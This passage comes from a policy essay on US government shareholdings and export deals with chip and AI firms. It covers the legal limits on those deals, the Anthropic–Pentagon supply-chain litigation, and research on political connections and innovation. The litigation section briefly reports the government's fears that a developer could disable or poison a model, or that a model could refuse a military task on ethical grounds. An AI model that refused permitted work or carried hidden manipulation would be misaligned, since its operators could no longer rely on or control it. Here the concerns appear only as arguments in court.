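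The explanation fits less well for 625 of the trades, which are labeled "unsolicited", meaning that the broker did not initiate them. Almost all took place in March, most were purchases, and they surged on the first trading day after the United States attacked Iran. One was a purchase of $1 million to $5 million in Apple stock, about a week before Trump publicly praised Tim Cook. The filing does not identify who ordered these trades, and it could have been an outside manager.

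It is unclear whether Trump made money on the trades, because he had to disclose only broad ranges for their value, not his profits. Bruce Sacerdote, an economist at Dartmouth who analysed the trades, found no strong evidence that they beat the market, even around policy changes. The filing therefore does not show that Trump traded on inside knowledge.

DeHaven argues that the conflict exists anyway, and this is right. A president who owns Nvidia shares gains when he approves Nvidia's exports, whoever bought the shares and whenever they did it. Companies and foreign governments can also read the disclosures. DeHaven quotes an American envoy who promotes Boeing's sales abroad: "If you want to make the president happy, buy Boeing." (The envoy may have been thinking of the trade balance.)

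Trump may soon have a personal stake in AI developers too. A portfolio that tracks an index buys companies when they join the index, so his would probably include Anthropic some time after it goes public, without anyone choosing the stock.

### Do the safeguards work?

Shares without votes keep officials out of a company's decisions, but the government still has a financial motive. Having an independent manager hold the shares can solve part of this problem. When the Federal Reserve rescued AIG, it put the government's shares in a trust so that it would not be both the insurer's controlling shareholder and a supervisor of the banks AIG did business with. The trust separated the people who voted the shares from the people who made the rules, but it could not stop a president from caring about the share price.

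Norway's oil fund avoids most of the conflict by investing only abroad. Its managers work at the central bank under rules from the finance ministry, may not hold more than 10 percent of a listed company, and publish every holding. The Norwegian government can do little to favour foreign companies such as Apple or Nvidia. An American AI fund could not avoid the conflict this way, because Washington regulates the companies it would invest in. Norway's domestic holdings, such as its two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor, are a closer comparison. Ministries own those shares directly, while separate agencies regulate safety.

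Publishing the government's stakes would be easy and useful, since no federal agency now produces a complete list of them. But Trump's disclosures show how little people can learn from vague ones. A useful list would include exact amounts, dates and the name of whoever made each decision, so that outsiders could compare purchases with changes in policy.

Datta wants the government to set an exit date or trigger before it invests, and to make the sale as automatic as possible. If the company is young, the government's shares could be the first sold when it goes public. Short holding periods have a long history in the United States, and Templin (2021) lists a preference for them among the norms of government investment. They suit a rescue or a new factory, but not a public wealth fund, whose purpose is to hold AI shares for decades while their value grows. The fund could sell part of each stake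 on a fixed schedule and buy shares in the rest of the economy. This would gradually reduce its interest in protecting AI developers, but the fund would also give up some of the gains it was set up to share.

Congress created a special inspector general for the 2008 rescue programme, with the power to audit the Treasury and investigate crimes involving the money. The office's work led to hundreds of convictions, mostly of bankers and fraudsters rather than the officials running the programme. In 2013 the office reported that the Treasury had approved excessive pay at rescued companies, but it could not reverse the decisions. An inspector for an AI fund would also need protection from dismissal, since Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office.

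Sandler would combine several of these safeguards in a single fund. Congress would authorise one publicly owned corporation to replace the separate investments by the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments. Its board could coordinate with political leaders but would not take orders from them. Sandler also suggests letting the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, review the government's investments much as it reviews private mergers, and tightening the rules for officials who know about a deal before it is public.

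This would be a clear improvement on the way the government bought into Intel. But the fund would control only the shares, and the president would still influence export licences, federal contracts and the release of new models. In the European phone industry, state shareholdings did less harm where regulators were independent. This suggests that, for AI developers, whether the officials who test models and grant licences can say no to the president matters more than who manages the fund.

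## What does American law allow, and who can enforce it?

No single American law sets out when the federal government may own part of a private company. An agency can use only the powers Congress has given it, and can spend money only for the purposes Congress chose. Whether a stake is legal therefore depends on the statute the agency used to acquire it.

### Four sources of authority

The Development Finance Corporation has the clearest authority to buy shares in companies, because the 2018 law that created it lets it do so as a minority investor. But Congress set it up to finance projects abroad, so it is poorly suited to taking a stake in OpenAI.

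The other agencies have a weaker legal basis for buying stakes. Sandler argues that the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments have no explicit authority to buy shares in listed companies, and that most or all of the early deals were not soundly based in federal spending law.

The CHIPS Act, which the Commerce Department used to take a stake in Intel, authorises grants, loans and loan guarantees, and does not mention shares. When Congress wants the government to take a stake, it usually says so. The 2008 bank rescue law, for example, required the Treasury to get warrants from the companies it helped. In 2022 Bernie Sanders proposed a similar condition for chip grants, but Congress left it out.

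The government's best answer is that the Act also lets the commerce secretary enter into "other transactions" on terms the secretary considers appropriate. Congress declined to require stakes but did not forbid them. The deal also did not need new money. In its securities filing, Intel (2025) described most of the payments as faster payment of money already promised under an existing agreement. This argument is respectable and probably better than Sandler allows. But the secretary presumably has to choose terms that help get chips made in America. The warrant does this by discouraging Intel from selling its factories, but it is harder to see how owning a tenth of the company does.

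Title III of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president expand the supply of materials that the military needs. It covers loans, purchases and promises to purchase, so the price floor for MP Materials and the commitment to buy its magnets clearly qualify. The government's shares in the company are harder to justify under Title III. According to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, they made the Defense Department the company's largest shareholder, with 15 percent. The department can argue that Title III also covers developing production capabilities, and that its money helps build a magnet factory just as much whether or not it gets shares in return.

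MP Materials warned investors that its deal might be undone, citing the "unconventional use of DPA Title III authority". Intel's warning was vaguer. The Nightly's *Intel says Trump deal has risks for shareholders, international sales* quotes the company as writing that "there may also be litigation related to the transaction or otherwise". Companies list every risk they can think of in investor filings, so Intel's sentence is weak evidence of a legal problem. MP's warning is stronger evidence because the company named the statute and called its use unconventional.

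The Energy Department has used its loan programmes to acquire stakes in companies, for example when it renegotiated a loan to the mining company Lithium Americas. The loan statutes give the department some discretion over terms, and lenders often take warrants as compensation for risk, as the department did when it lent money to Tesla in 2010. That precedent would not support buying a stake in a company that wasn't borrowing from the department.

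None of these laws was written for buying part of an AI developer. If OpenAI donated its shares, the government would not need money to buy them, and some agencies can legally accept gifts. But the Constitution forbids taking money out of the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress. The president might therefore be able to accept OpenAI's shares without Congress, but would need Congress to set up a public wealth fund that paid the returns to citizens.

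### Can the government sell permission to export?

The payments for chip exports raise more serious doubts because the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a port charge on exports because exporters paid a percentage of their cargo's value instead of a fee that matched their use of the port. The 15 percent that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay was also a percentage of value, at a far higher rate than the port charge.

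The government can argue that the payment is not a tax, because Nvidia had no right to sell these chips to China and agreed to pay for an exception that officials could lawfully have refused. But this reasoning would leave very little of the constitutional ban on export taxes, since Congress could prohibit soybean exports and then sell farmers permission to export at 15 percent of the price.

The agreement also raises a problem under Congress's power to tax. Only Congress can levy taxes, though it can delegate some choices to the president if it does so clearly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to put tariffs on them. A president who claims that a power to control exports includes a power to charge for them faces much the same objection, and Congress has been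 more explicit about export fees. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government would have to argue that this covers only administrative charges, not a price for the licence itself. That reading is possible, but it would mean that Congress barred officials from charging even a small fee to process an application while letting them charge hundreds of millions of dollars to approve it.

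Sandler points out that even if the payment is not a tax, officials who demand property in return for a regulatory benefit may be taking it without the compensation that the Constitution requires. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop in return for being allowed to sell the rest. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a case about building permits, it held that a payment demanded for a permit must be related and roughly proportional to the harm the project would do. Money paid to the Treasury does nothing to limit the military uses of a chip in China. The government has a fairly good answer, though. Exporting advanced chips is not an ordinary business like selling raisins, and the Court has never applied the rule about building permits to export licences.

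The 25 percent tariff on the H200 is easier to defend. It is formally a tax on imports, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. But these chips enter the United States only to be re-exported, so a court that looked at the substance of the arrangement might consider it an export tax.

### Why a doubtful deal may never reach a court

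Someone who thinks a government action is illegal can challenge it in an American court only if they have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the government caused and a court could remedy. Since 1923 the Supreme Court has held that paying federal taxes is almost never enough, because each taxpayer's interest in the Treasury is tiny and shared by everyone. Members of Congress who sue usually lack standing too.

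A competitor has a better chance in court. If a rival chipmaker lost a large order to Intel after officials pressured the customer, it would have a real injury, but it would have to show that the government's shareholding caused the loss and that cancelling the shares would help. The customer could testify that it chose Intel for its own reasons. The rival would also be suing the government that decides on its export licences and tariffs.

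The company has the clearest injury, but it signed the agreement. Its shareholders may not be able to sue in its place, as the litigation over the AIG rescue showed. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the terms, and in 2015 the trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand almost 80 percent of the company in return for a loan. The judge awarded Starr nothing, because AIG's shares would probably have been worthless without the rescue. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim. It held that the right to sue belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to use it, so Starr could not challenge the stake even if the government had lacked authority to take it.

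Sandler predicted in 2025 that a shareholder, competitor or taxpayer would eventually sue and stop the new deals. An Intel shareholder did sue, and the case has led to the disclosure of the board papers about the pressure on the company. But judges in shareholder suits usually decide whether directors did their duty, and a board that accepted a bad deal to avoid something worse may well have done so. A judge can decide that question without ruling on the Commerce Department's powers.

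A company that agreed to pay the government can sometimes recover the money if officials had no right to demand it. In *Suwannee Steamship v. United States* (1960), a federal court ordered the government to return money that a shipping company had paid for approval to transfer a vessel abroad, even though the company had agreed to pay. Nvidia would have a decent claim to recover anything it paid for licences. It still chose to negotiate, understandably, since the same officials control its access to the Chinese market. A firm generally has six years to bring such a claim, so it can wait for another administration.

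### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic did go to court, but over a contract rather than a stake. The fullest account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on 27 August 2026.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable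 enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

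The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have barred a defence contractor's accountants from using Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

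Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes that let officials keep a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Section 3252, a 2010 law, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers what "any person" might do. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

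In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government appealed a week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In her final ruling in August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and had violated the company's right to due process by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors and that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252.

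The evidence of a security risk was thin. The department's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who worried mainly that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government then dropped that argument and said instead that the company might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, saying "I think we are very close here," two days after writing that Anthropic was a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

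Judge Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and found too little evidence of final decisions at five agencies, including NASA. She also stressed that the Defense Department could buy AI from any company it liked. The president was not a party to the case, so she enforced the ruling through the agencies that had carried out his order. American courts often deal with unlawful presidential orders this way.

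The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the same three judges ruled two to one for the department.

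Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each version of Claude and the department needs new versions, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would train in its own limits. Katsas found no retaliation because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. He excused the lack of advance notice because the company had a chance to respond afterwards, and the department had turned it down.

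Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions in a contract. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

This seems the better reading, partly because of what the majority's reading would allow. Every AI developer shapes its models through training. If that alone creates the risk, the statute could also cover OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the secretary could choose which of them to treat as a danger. That kind of discretion makes a firm's fortunes depend on its standing with officials. The majority had a fair point about the department's needs, since no military wants to discover during an operation that its software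 will refuse a task on ethical grounds, but the department could have met that need by hiring another company.

The Pentagon can currently remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings do not strictly conflict, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law and did not restore the government-wide ban or the boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, warning of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not answered by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing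 because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So an AI developer that was out of favour with the government got real but partial protection. Anthropic lost one very large customer and may not get it back. Without Judge Lin's orders, it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Ant Group had no comparable remedy in 2020. The government kept working with Anthropic while the cases continued, and several agencies began using or preparing to use its Mythos model in the spring. Anthropic's technology may have protected it almost as much as the courts did, and a developer with weaker technology could not count on that protection.

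### Law firms and tariffs

Judges have ruled against the administration in other disputes with private firms. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Each won in the district court before a different judge, and George W. Bush had appointed two of the judges. The government appealed.

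But nine other large firms made deals with the White House instead, promising a combined total of nearly $1 billion in free legal work. More than twice as many firms settled as sued, even though law firms can judge the strength of their case better than any chipmaker could. A firm that wins in court can still lose clients who don't want to hire an enemy of the president.

A group of states and small importers, including an educational toy company and a wine merchant, brought the tariff case that reached the Supreme Court. The largest importers mostly stayed out until others had done most of the difficult work. The majority that ruled against Trump included two of his own appointees, so the Court does not simply do what the president wants. The ruling applied to every importer, including those too cautious to sue. A ruling about a privately negotiated stake would rarely help others as much,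 since the next deal would have different terms and perhaps rest on a different statute.

### What Congress has done

Congress has so far done more to expand federal shareholding than to limit it, mainly by widening the Development Finance Corporation's powers. In Sandler's view, the administration set a good example by asking Congress for those powers first. Sanders's bill would expand federal shareholding much further.

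Congress could settle most of the doubts about the other agencies with a short statute. It could let Commerce, Defense and Energy hold shares under published conditions, order them to sell the shares they have, or forbid them to spend money on more. It could also require a public register of every stake. Congress has less freedom over the export payments because the constitutional ban on export taxes binds it as well as the president, though it can repeal its own ban on licence fees.

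The Anthropic dispute has produced a narrower proposal. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, a pending defence bill would stop the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. That would address Judge Henderson's worry, provided Congress amends the 2018 law, on which the surviving designation rests. Changing Section 3252 alone would add little to what Anthropic has already won in California.

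## Do political connections make firms more or less innovative?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave other AI developers a good reason to want political connections. Economists have studied how such connections affect innovation, using data on Italian payrolls, the deaths of Chinese company directors and American campaign donations, and have found both positive and negative effects.

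A political connection can help a firm innovate by getting it a subsidy, a cheap loan or a quick permit. It can also help the firm learn about future rules. Research is expensive, takes years to pay off and is hard to undo, so a firm that does not know what the rules will be has a reason to wait. A firm with a contact on the relevant committee can find out and start sooner.

But a connection can also protect a firm from competition, for example if an official holds up a rival's licence. The firm then has less need for a better product and may get a higher return from cultivating officials than from running a laboratory. Both effects can occur at the same firm, and economic theory does not settle which is stronger, as Dad and Nguyen (2024) point out about American lobbying in *Lobbying, Innovation and Aggregate Productivity*.

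*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) combines the two effects in a model where red tape adds to every firm's costs and a political connection removes it. Suppose that red tape costs each firm 5 percent of its sales and that a connection costs €100,000 a year. A firm that sells €1 million a year would save only €50,000, so it doesn't get connected. A firm that sells €10 million would save €500,000, so it does, and it can then produce more cheaply. If a newcomer can make the same product for 3 percent less but still faces the red tape, it cannot undercut the connected firm. The connection therefore lowers the older firm's costs at first, but later keeps out a more efficient competitor.

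### Successful firms attract connections

Connected firms tend to be large and successful. In Italy, about 45 percent of firms with more than 100 workers employ a local politician, compared with an average of about 4.5 percent across industries. In *All the President's Friends*, Brown and Huang studied visits to the Obama White House by executives of 1,500 large American companies. About 11 percent of the companies sent an executive in a typical year, but those companies made up about 40 percent of the group's market value.

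Even when politically connected firms are successful, their connections may not be the reason. A company that has just invented something valuable has money to donate, and politicians want to be associated with it. But a company whose products are falling behind may also turn to politicians for help. A simple comparison of connected and unconnected firms could therefore make connections look better or worse for innovation than they are.

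The best studies avoid this problem by using events that changed a firm's connections for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as a very close election or a sudden death.

### Close elections in Italy

Italian local politicians can keep private jobs while in office, so Akcigit and colleagues could match the national register of politicians with social security records for private-sector workers from 1993 to 2014. They added company accounts, election results and European patent applications. They count a firm as connected in any year it employs a local politician. In 63 percent of cases, a firm gets its first connection because an existing employee wins office, not because it hires a politician.

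They ranked the 20 largest firms in each narrow industry and region, and found that the market leaders had the most politicians and the fewest patent applications per 100 white-collar workers. They call this a "leadership paradox".

The pattern is striking, but it is weak evidence that connections reduce innovation. It covers only firms that patent, and measures patents relative to a firm's size. Large American firms also patent less for their size, so big companies may do less research per employee whether or not they have political connections.

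The close elections are better evidence. Italy held more than 36,000 municipal elections in these years, and the winner's margin was under 2 percentage points in about 2,400 of them. The researchers compared firms that employed a politician from the party that barely won with firms that employed one from the party that barely lost. Luck largely decided which firms ended up with a friend in power, so it is reasonable to credit that friend with any difference afterwards. (Almost no firms had hedged by employing politicians from both sides.)

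Firms tied to politicians who narrowly won grew much more in size than firms tied to those who narrowly lost, but their productivity (how much they produce from a given amount of labour and capital) grew no faster. Part of the gap in size growth arose because firms tied to the losers did especially badly, according to *Connecting to power*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research.

The main results of this test concern size and productivity, so the link between connections and patents is still only a correlation. The test also compares firms connected to politicians in power with firms connected to politicians out of power, not with unconnected firms. About 97 percent of the politicians worked at the municipal level, mostly as ordinary council members. They might speed up a building permit, but they could not block a foreign competitor or award a defence contract.

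The effects on whole markets fit the model. In markets where more existing firms had connections, fewer new firms entered, and those that did were more likely to be connected themselves. The researchers estimate that connections raised Italian output by 1.2 percent because they relieved firms of red tape, but reduced the present value of output by 3 percent because they slowed innovation and the replacement of old firms by better ones. These figures are rough because they depend on the model. Red tape also made knowing a politician more valuable, and the researchers put its total cost at 4 percent of output.

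### Losing a connection in China

Private Chinese companies have often appointed retired officials as independent directors, who sit on the board but don't otherwise work for the company. *Political Connections, Competition, and Innovation* (Cheng and Li, 2023) uses a hand-collected sample of unexpected deaths among these directors and finds that a company's patent applications rose by 34 percent, or 14 applications, after it lost its connection. These numbers imply that the companies had been filing about 41 applications, so they were already serious about patenting. The increase was larger when the director had held a higher rank or when the company operated in the area the director used to govern.

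This suggests that the connection had been holding research back. The company's behaviour changed more when the director it lost had run its home province, presumably because such a director could do more for it. Cheng and Li conclude that companies faced more competition after the death and moved money from seeking favours into innovation. Their companion paper, *What Do Private Firms Do after Losing Political Capital* (Li and Cheng, 2020), found that such companies also got fewer bank loans and tax benefits, but raised their investment in physical capital by 28 percent.

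However, Cheng (2018), in *Estimating the value of political connections in China*, found that a private company's share price fell by an average of 3.61 percent within ten trading days of such a death. Investors evidently thought the lost favours were worth more than whatever the company would do to replace them. If so, a company could be right to keep its connection even though the country would get more research without it.

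The main weakness of this research is that a retired official's death may have deprived the company of useful advice as well as political access. Sudden deaths of directors are also rare, so a few unusual companies could affect the averages.

Zhong and Zheng (2025), in *Do political connections stifle firm innovation?*, studied companies that lost political connections when China's anti-corruption campaigns unexpectedly removed high-ranking officials between 1999 and 2015. They compared the change in patenting at these companies with the change at other companies over the same period. The companies that lost a connection filed significantly more patent applications, especially if they faced strong competition or already had a lot of technical knowledge, but they did not necessarily receive more patents.

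An official's arrest is harder to interpret than a director's death because it can do more than remove a connection. It can frighten the company, which may then want to look like an honest business that makes things. It can also affect the companies used for comparison. In *Scarcity Premium*, a study of China's central inspection teams, companies punished for corruption lost 16 percent of their government sales while their main competitors gained 9 percent. Still, the two designs have different flaws, and applications rise in both when a connection disappears, so neither result is likely to be a fluke.

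Connections may also affect how well a company runs its existing business. Weiting Zheng and Kulwant Singh (2025) studied Chinese television makers from 1993 to 2003, when deregulation brought many new competitors into the industry. They estimated each company's risk of failure and how far its efficiency fell short of the best in the industry. Competition normally makes companies either improve or close. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *The "Red Queen" effect of political ties on corporate performance*, companies with current or former political figures among their leaders were less likely to fail, but competition improved their efficiency less. Ties to local government had these effects when the competition was local, and ties to the central government had them when it was national.

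Some of this could be because connections keep weak companies open. The connected group would then contain more weak companies and look less efficient, even if no manager had become lazier. That would still be bad for the industry, because the weak companies would hold on to workers and capital that better ones could use.

### When connections go with more research

Chinese officials also give out a great deal of research money. Fang, Lerner and colleagues, in *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation*, report that subsidies pay for a quarter of Chinese firms' research and development. Cheng, Fan and colleagues, in *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?*, found that firms with political connections were more likely to get innovation subsidies, and that connections mattered more than state ownership. Firms that got the subsidies applied for and received more patents.

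A connected Chinese firm can patent more because its connections help it fund research. It is less clear whether the extra patents are any good. Officials who have to show results can count patents much more easily than they can judge their quality, so a firm that wants another subsidy has a strong incentive to file more. Other firms might also have produced more with the same money. Fang and colleagues found that after the anti-corruption campaign began in 2012, subsidies depended more on a firm's record of efficient innovation and less on its corruption-related spending. Subsidies had a significant positive association with later innovation only after the campaign began.

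The type of connection may matter too. Zhou, Qian and Li (2023), in *Political connection heterogeneity and firm innovation*, distinguish between ties private Chinese firms inherit and ties they earn, and link each type to a different mix of small improvements and radical innovation.

The best American evidence that connections help comes from the 1994 congressional elections. Republicans unexpectedly won the House of Representatives, and its new leader, Newt Gingrich, passed over senior colleagues to make four junior members committee chairmen. Companies that had donated to these four unexpectedly gained a connection to a committee chairman. Ovtchinnikov, Reza and Wu, in *Political activism and firm innovation*, found that these donors' average number of patent applications rose from 4.8 in 1994 to 8.4 in 1999, while applications from a comparison group barely changed.

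They think the donors were getting information. Companies that made political donations changed their research before the law changed, as if they knew what was coming. The donors' advantage in patenting was significant only among companies that sold nothing to the government, so government contracts probably don't explain it. Other companies in the same industry or area also patented somewhat more, whereas they should have patented less if they had been blocked from the market.

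Four chairmen are a small sample to base a theory on, though. They oversaw particular industries, and the late 1990s were extraordinary for only some industries. The comparison group only partly accounts for this difference.

*Elite Patronage and Firm Innovation in China* (2026) also suggests that political certainty encourages research. It found that listed companies were more likely to raise their research spending when their local leaders belonged to the supreme leader's network. The companies seem to have treated this as a sign that local policy would be stable. The connection belonged to the leaders rather than the companies, so any company in the area could benefit from it.

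These results are compatible with the studies of lost connections if the effect on innovation depends on the kind of favour a company receives. A research subsidy or early knowledge of a law is worth more to a company that does research, while a tax break or a protected market is worth just as much to one that does none. No study here tests this explanation directly, but it fits most of the findings.

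### Corruption and access in the United States

The United States has no close equivalent of the Chinese studies of directors' deaths and innovation. The nearest US evidence of harm to innovation comes from research on corruption. In *Does Political Corruption Impede Firm Innovation?*, Huang and Yuan (2020) compared listed companies by the number of public officials per capita convicted of corruption in federal cases in the district where each company had its headquarters. In an earlier draft covering 1990 to 2006, they found that companies in districts with above-average corruption had about 7 percent fewer patents than companies elsewhere, and that their patents each received about 8 percent fewer citations from later patents.

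Corrupt places may also differ from others in other ways. Huang and Yuan controlled for many of these differences and got similar results from states that had adopted strong freedom of information laws, which make corruption harder to hide. Convictions also depend on how hard prosecutors look, and the District of Columbia ranks as the most corrupt district partly because it has so many officials per resident.

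The study also isn't really about companies with political friends. One explanation Huang and Yuan offer is extortion. An inventor needs permits, so a corrupt official can wait for the project to succeed and then demand a share. Their other explanation, that corruption weakens the threat of competition, is closer to the Italian story. The finding is therefore more relevant to a company that officials can threaten, as they threatened Anthropic, than to one they like.

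American investors value political access. Brown and Huang identified 2,401 White House meetings between executives and federal officials from 2009 to 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the company's shares returned an average of 0.38 percent more than expected from the market's movements. The gain was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 percent for the others.

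Trump's victory in 2016 helps separate the value of White House access from the possibility that executives might simply visit when their companies are doing well. Companies with access to the Obama White House underperformed similar companies by about 0.70 percent in the three days after the election, although their ability to make products had not declined. After their visits, these companies had also received more government contracts than comparable companies, and there were signs that regulators treated them more favourably.

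Other studies find similar or larger effects. *The Value of Corporate Political Connections* (2018) found that when a member of Congress died suddenly, companies that had donated to that member lost an average of 0.60 percent of their value within a week. *Political Connections and Firm Value*, by Do, Lee and Nguyen, found that companies whose directors had social ties to the winners of close elections for governor gained 3.89 percent in value, with larger gains in more corrupt states.

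These studies measure how much a connection is worth to shareholders. That value can rise whether the company uses its access to plan better research or to escape an investigation. Still, the studies show that American companies have had a financial reason to seek access since long before 2025.

### What a patent count misses

Most of this evidence depends on patents, because governments record them and researchers can count them. A company applies for a patent because it wants to protect an idea or appear to have one worth protecting. An examiner then decides whether the idea is new enough, which took about two years on average in the American data. Later patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, so researchers often use citations as a rough measure of quality.

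A patent count gives a new bottle cap shape the same weight as a new cancer drug. It also leaves out inventions that companies keep secret, which could matter for the American corruption study. UNSW BusinessThink's *When corruption silences innovation and R&D transparency* describes research finding that corrupt officials target companies that look likely to be very profitable. A company in a corrupt district might therefore invent as much as others but publish fewer of its inventions. Huang and Yuan partly address this concern by showing that their result also holds for announcements of new products.

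The problem is worst for the Chinese studies that count applications. Local governments in China paid companies to file patents for years, until the national patent office told them to stop in 2021. China also taxes certified high-technology companies at 15 percent rather than 25, and patents help a company get certified. The companies Cheng and Li studied lost tax benefits when their directors died, so some of the extra applications may have been attempts to regain those benefits. Zhong and Zheng found no clear rise in granted patents, which makes this explanation more plausible. If examiners rejected most of the extra applications, the companies may have filed more of them without becoming much more innovative.

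Patents are an especially poor measure of innovation by AI developers because a patent count would miss most of what makes one developer's model better than another's. Developers usually keep their most valuable knowledge secret, including how they select training data and which of their experiments failed. DeepSeek, by contrast, gives away its models for others to use.

### From Italian firms to AI developers

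The best-supported finding is that political connections help a firm grow without making it more productive. It comes from the best data and the best natural experiment, and it does not rely on patent data. The claim that connections reduce innovation has decent support in China, at least for patent applications, but the American evidence is mixed. The effects of connections may also vary with how tightly a country's law constrains officials.

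All of these studies report averages over many firms, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they are under unusually strong pressure to innovate. A television maker with a protected local market could sell an outdated set for years, whereas an AI developer's customers can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Political allies in Washington could keep American rivals short of chips or contracts, but they could not stop DeepSeek from releasing a better model. So there is little reason to expect political protection to make the leading developers cut back on research soon.

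AI developers have strong reasons to seek political connections. In Italy, connections were most common in industries with a lot of regulation and bureaucracy, and Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018), in an earlier version of their paper, found no significant link between connections and how much an industry sold to the government. AI developers need permits and electricity for their data centres, export licences to use some chips abroad and, since the summer of 2026, sometimes the government's agreement before they release a model.

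The benefits of connections may also be smaller in AI than in Italy. An Italian councillor can spare one firm paperwork without adding to another's. But advanced chips and large supplies of electricity are scarce, so an official who gives one developer priority delays another. The country gains only if the favoured developer makes better use of the chips or power.

New companies would probably suffer most. A start-up with a better way of training models would still need chips, power and permission to release its product, all of which a connected incumbent could get more easily. Investors might then decide not to fund it, and its model would never be built. The Italian data show fewer new firms in markets where more firms have political connections, although they do not prove that the connections were the cause.

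None of these studies examines a government shareholding like the one OpenAI reportedly offered. They examine ties through employees, directors, donations and meetings, and many of these ties lose their value when an official dies or a party loses an election. A government shareholding would not end when the administration that acquired it left office, so any favours it brought a developer might disadvantage competitors long after the next election.

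## How does the rule of law change what connections do to innovation?

The strength of a country's courts may explain the mixed findings on connections and innovation. Where courts are weak, a powerful rival or official can take a firm's invention, or the factory that makes it, so the firm may need an ally in government before research is worth paying for. Connections should therefore support research in these countries. Where courts are strong, a firm can already keep what it invents, so connections can add little except favours and should draw effort away from research.

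Boudreaux (2019) argues in *When does privatization spur entrepreneurial performance?* that political connections often substitute for poor legal and market institutions, so where these are poor, "who you know becomes relatively more important than what you know". This plausibly explains how some Chinese firms grew. East Hope, for example, could rely on the city of Sanmenxia to let it make aluminium when it could not rely on a court.

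In both countries, though, the single-country studies found the opposite of what this hypothesis predicts. Chinese companies filed more patent applications after they lost a connection, and American companies filed more after they unexpectedly gained one in 1994.

### Protection and favours

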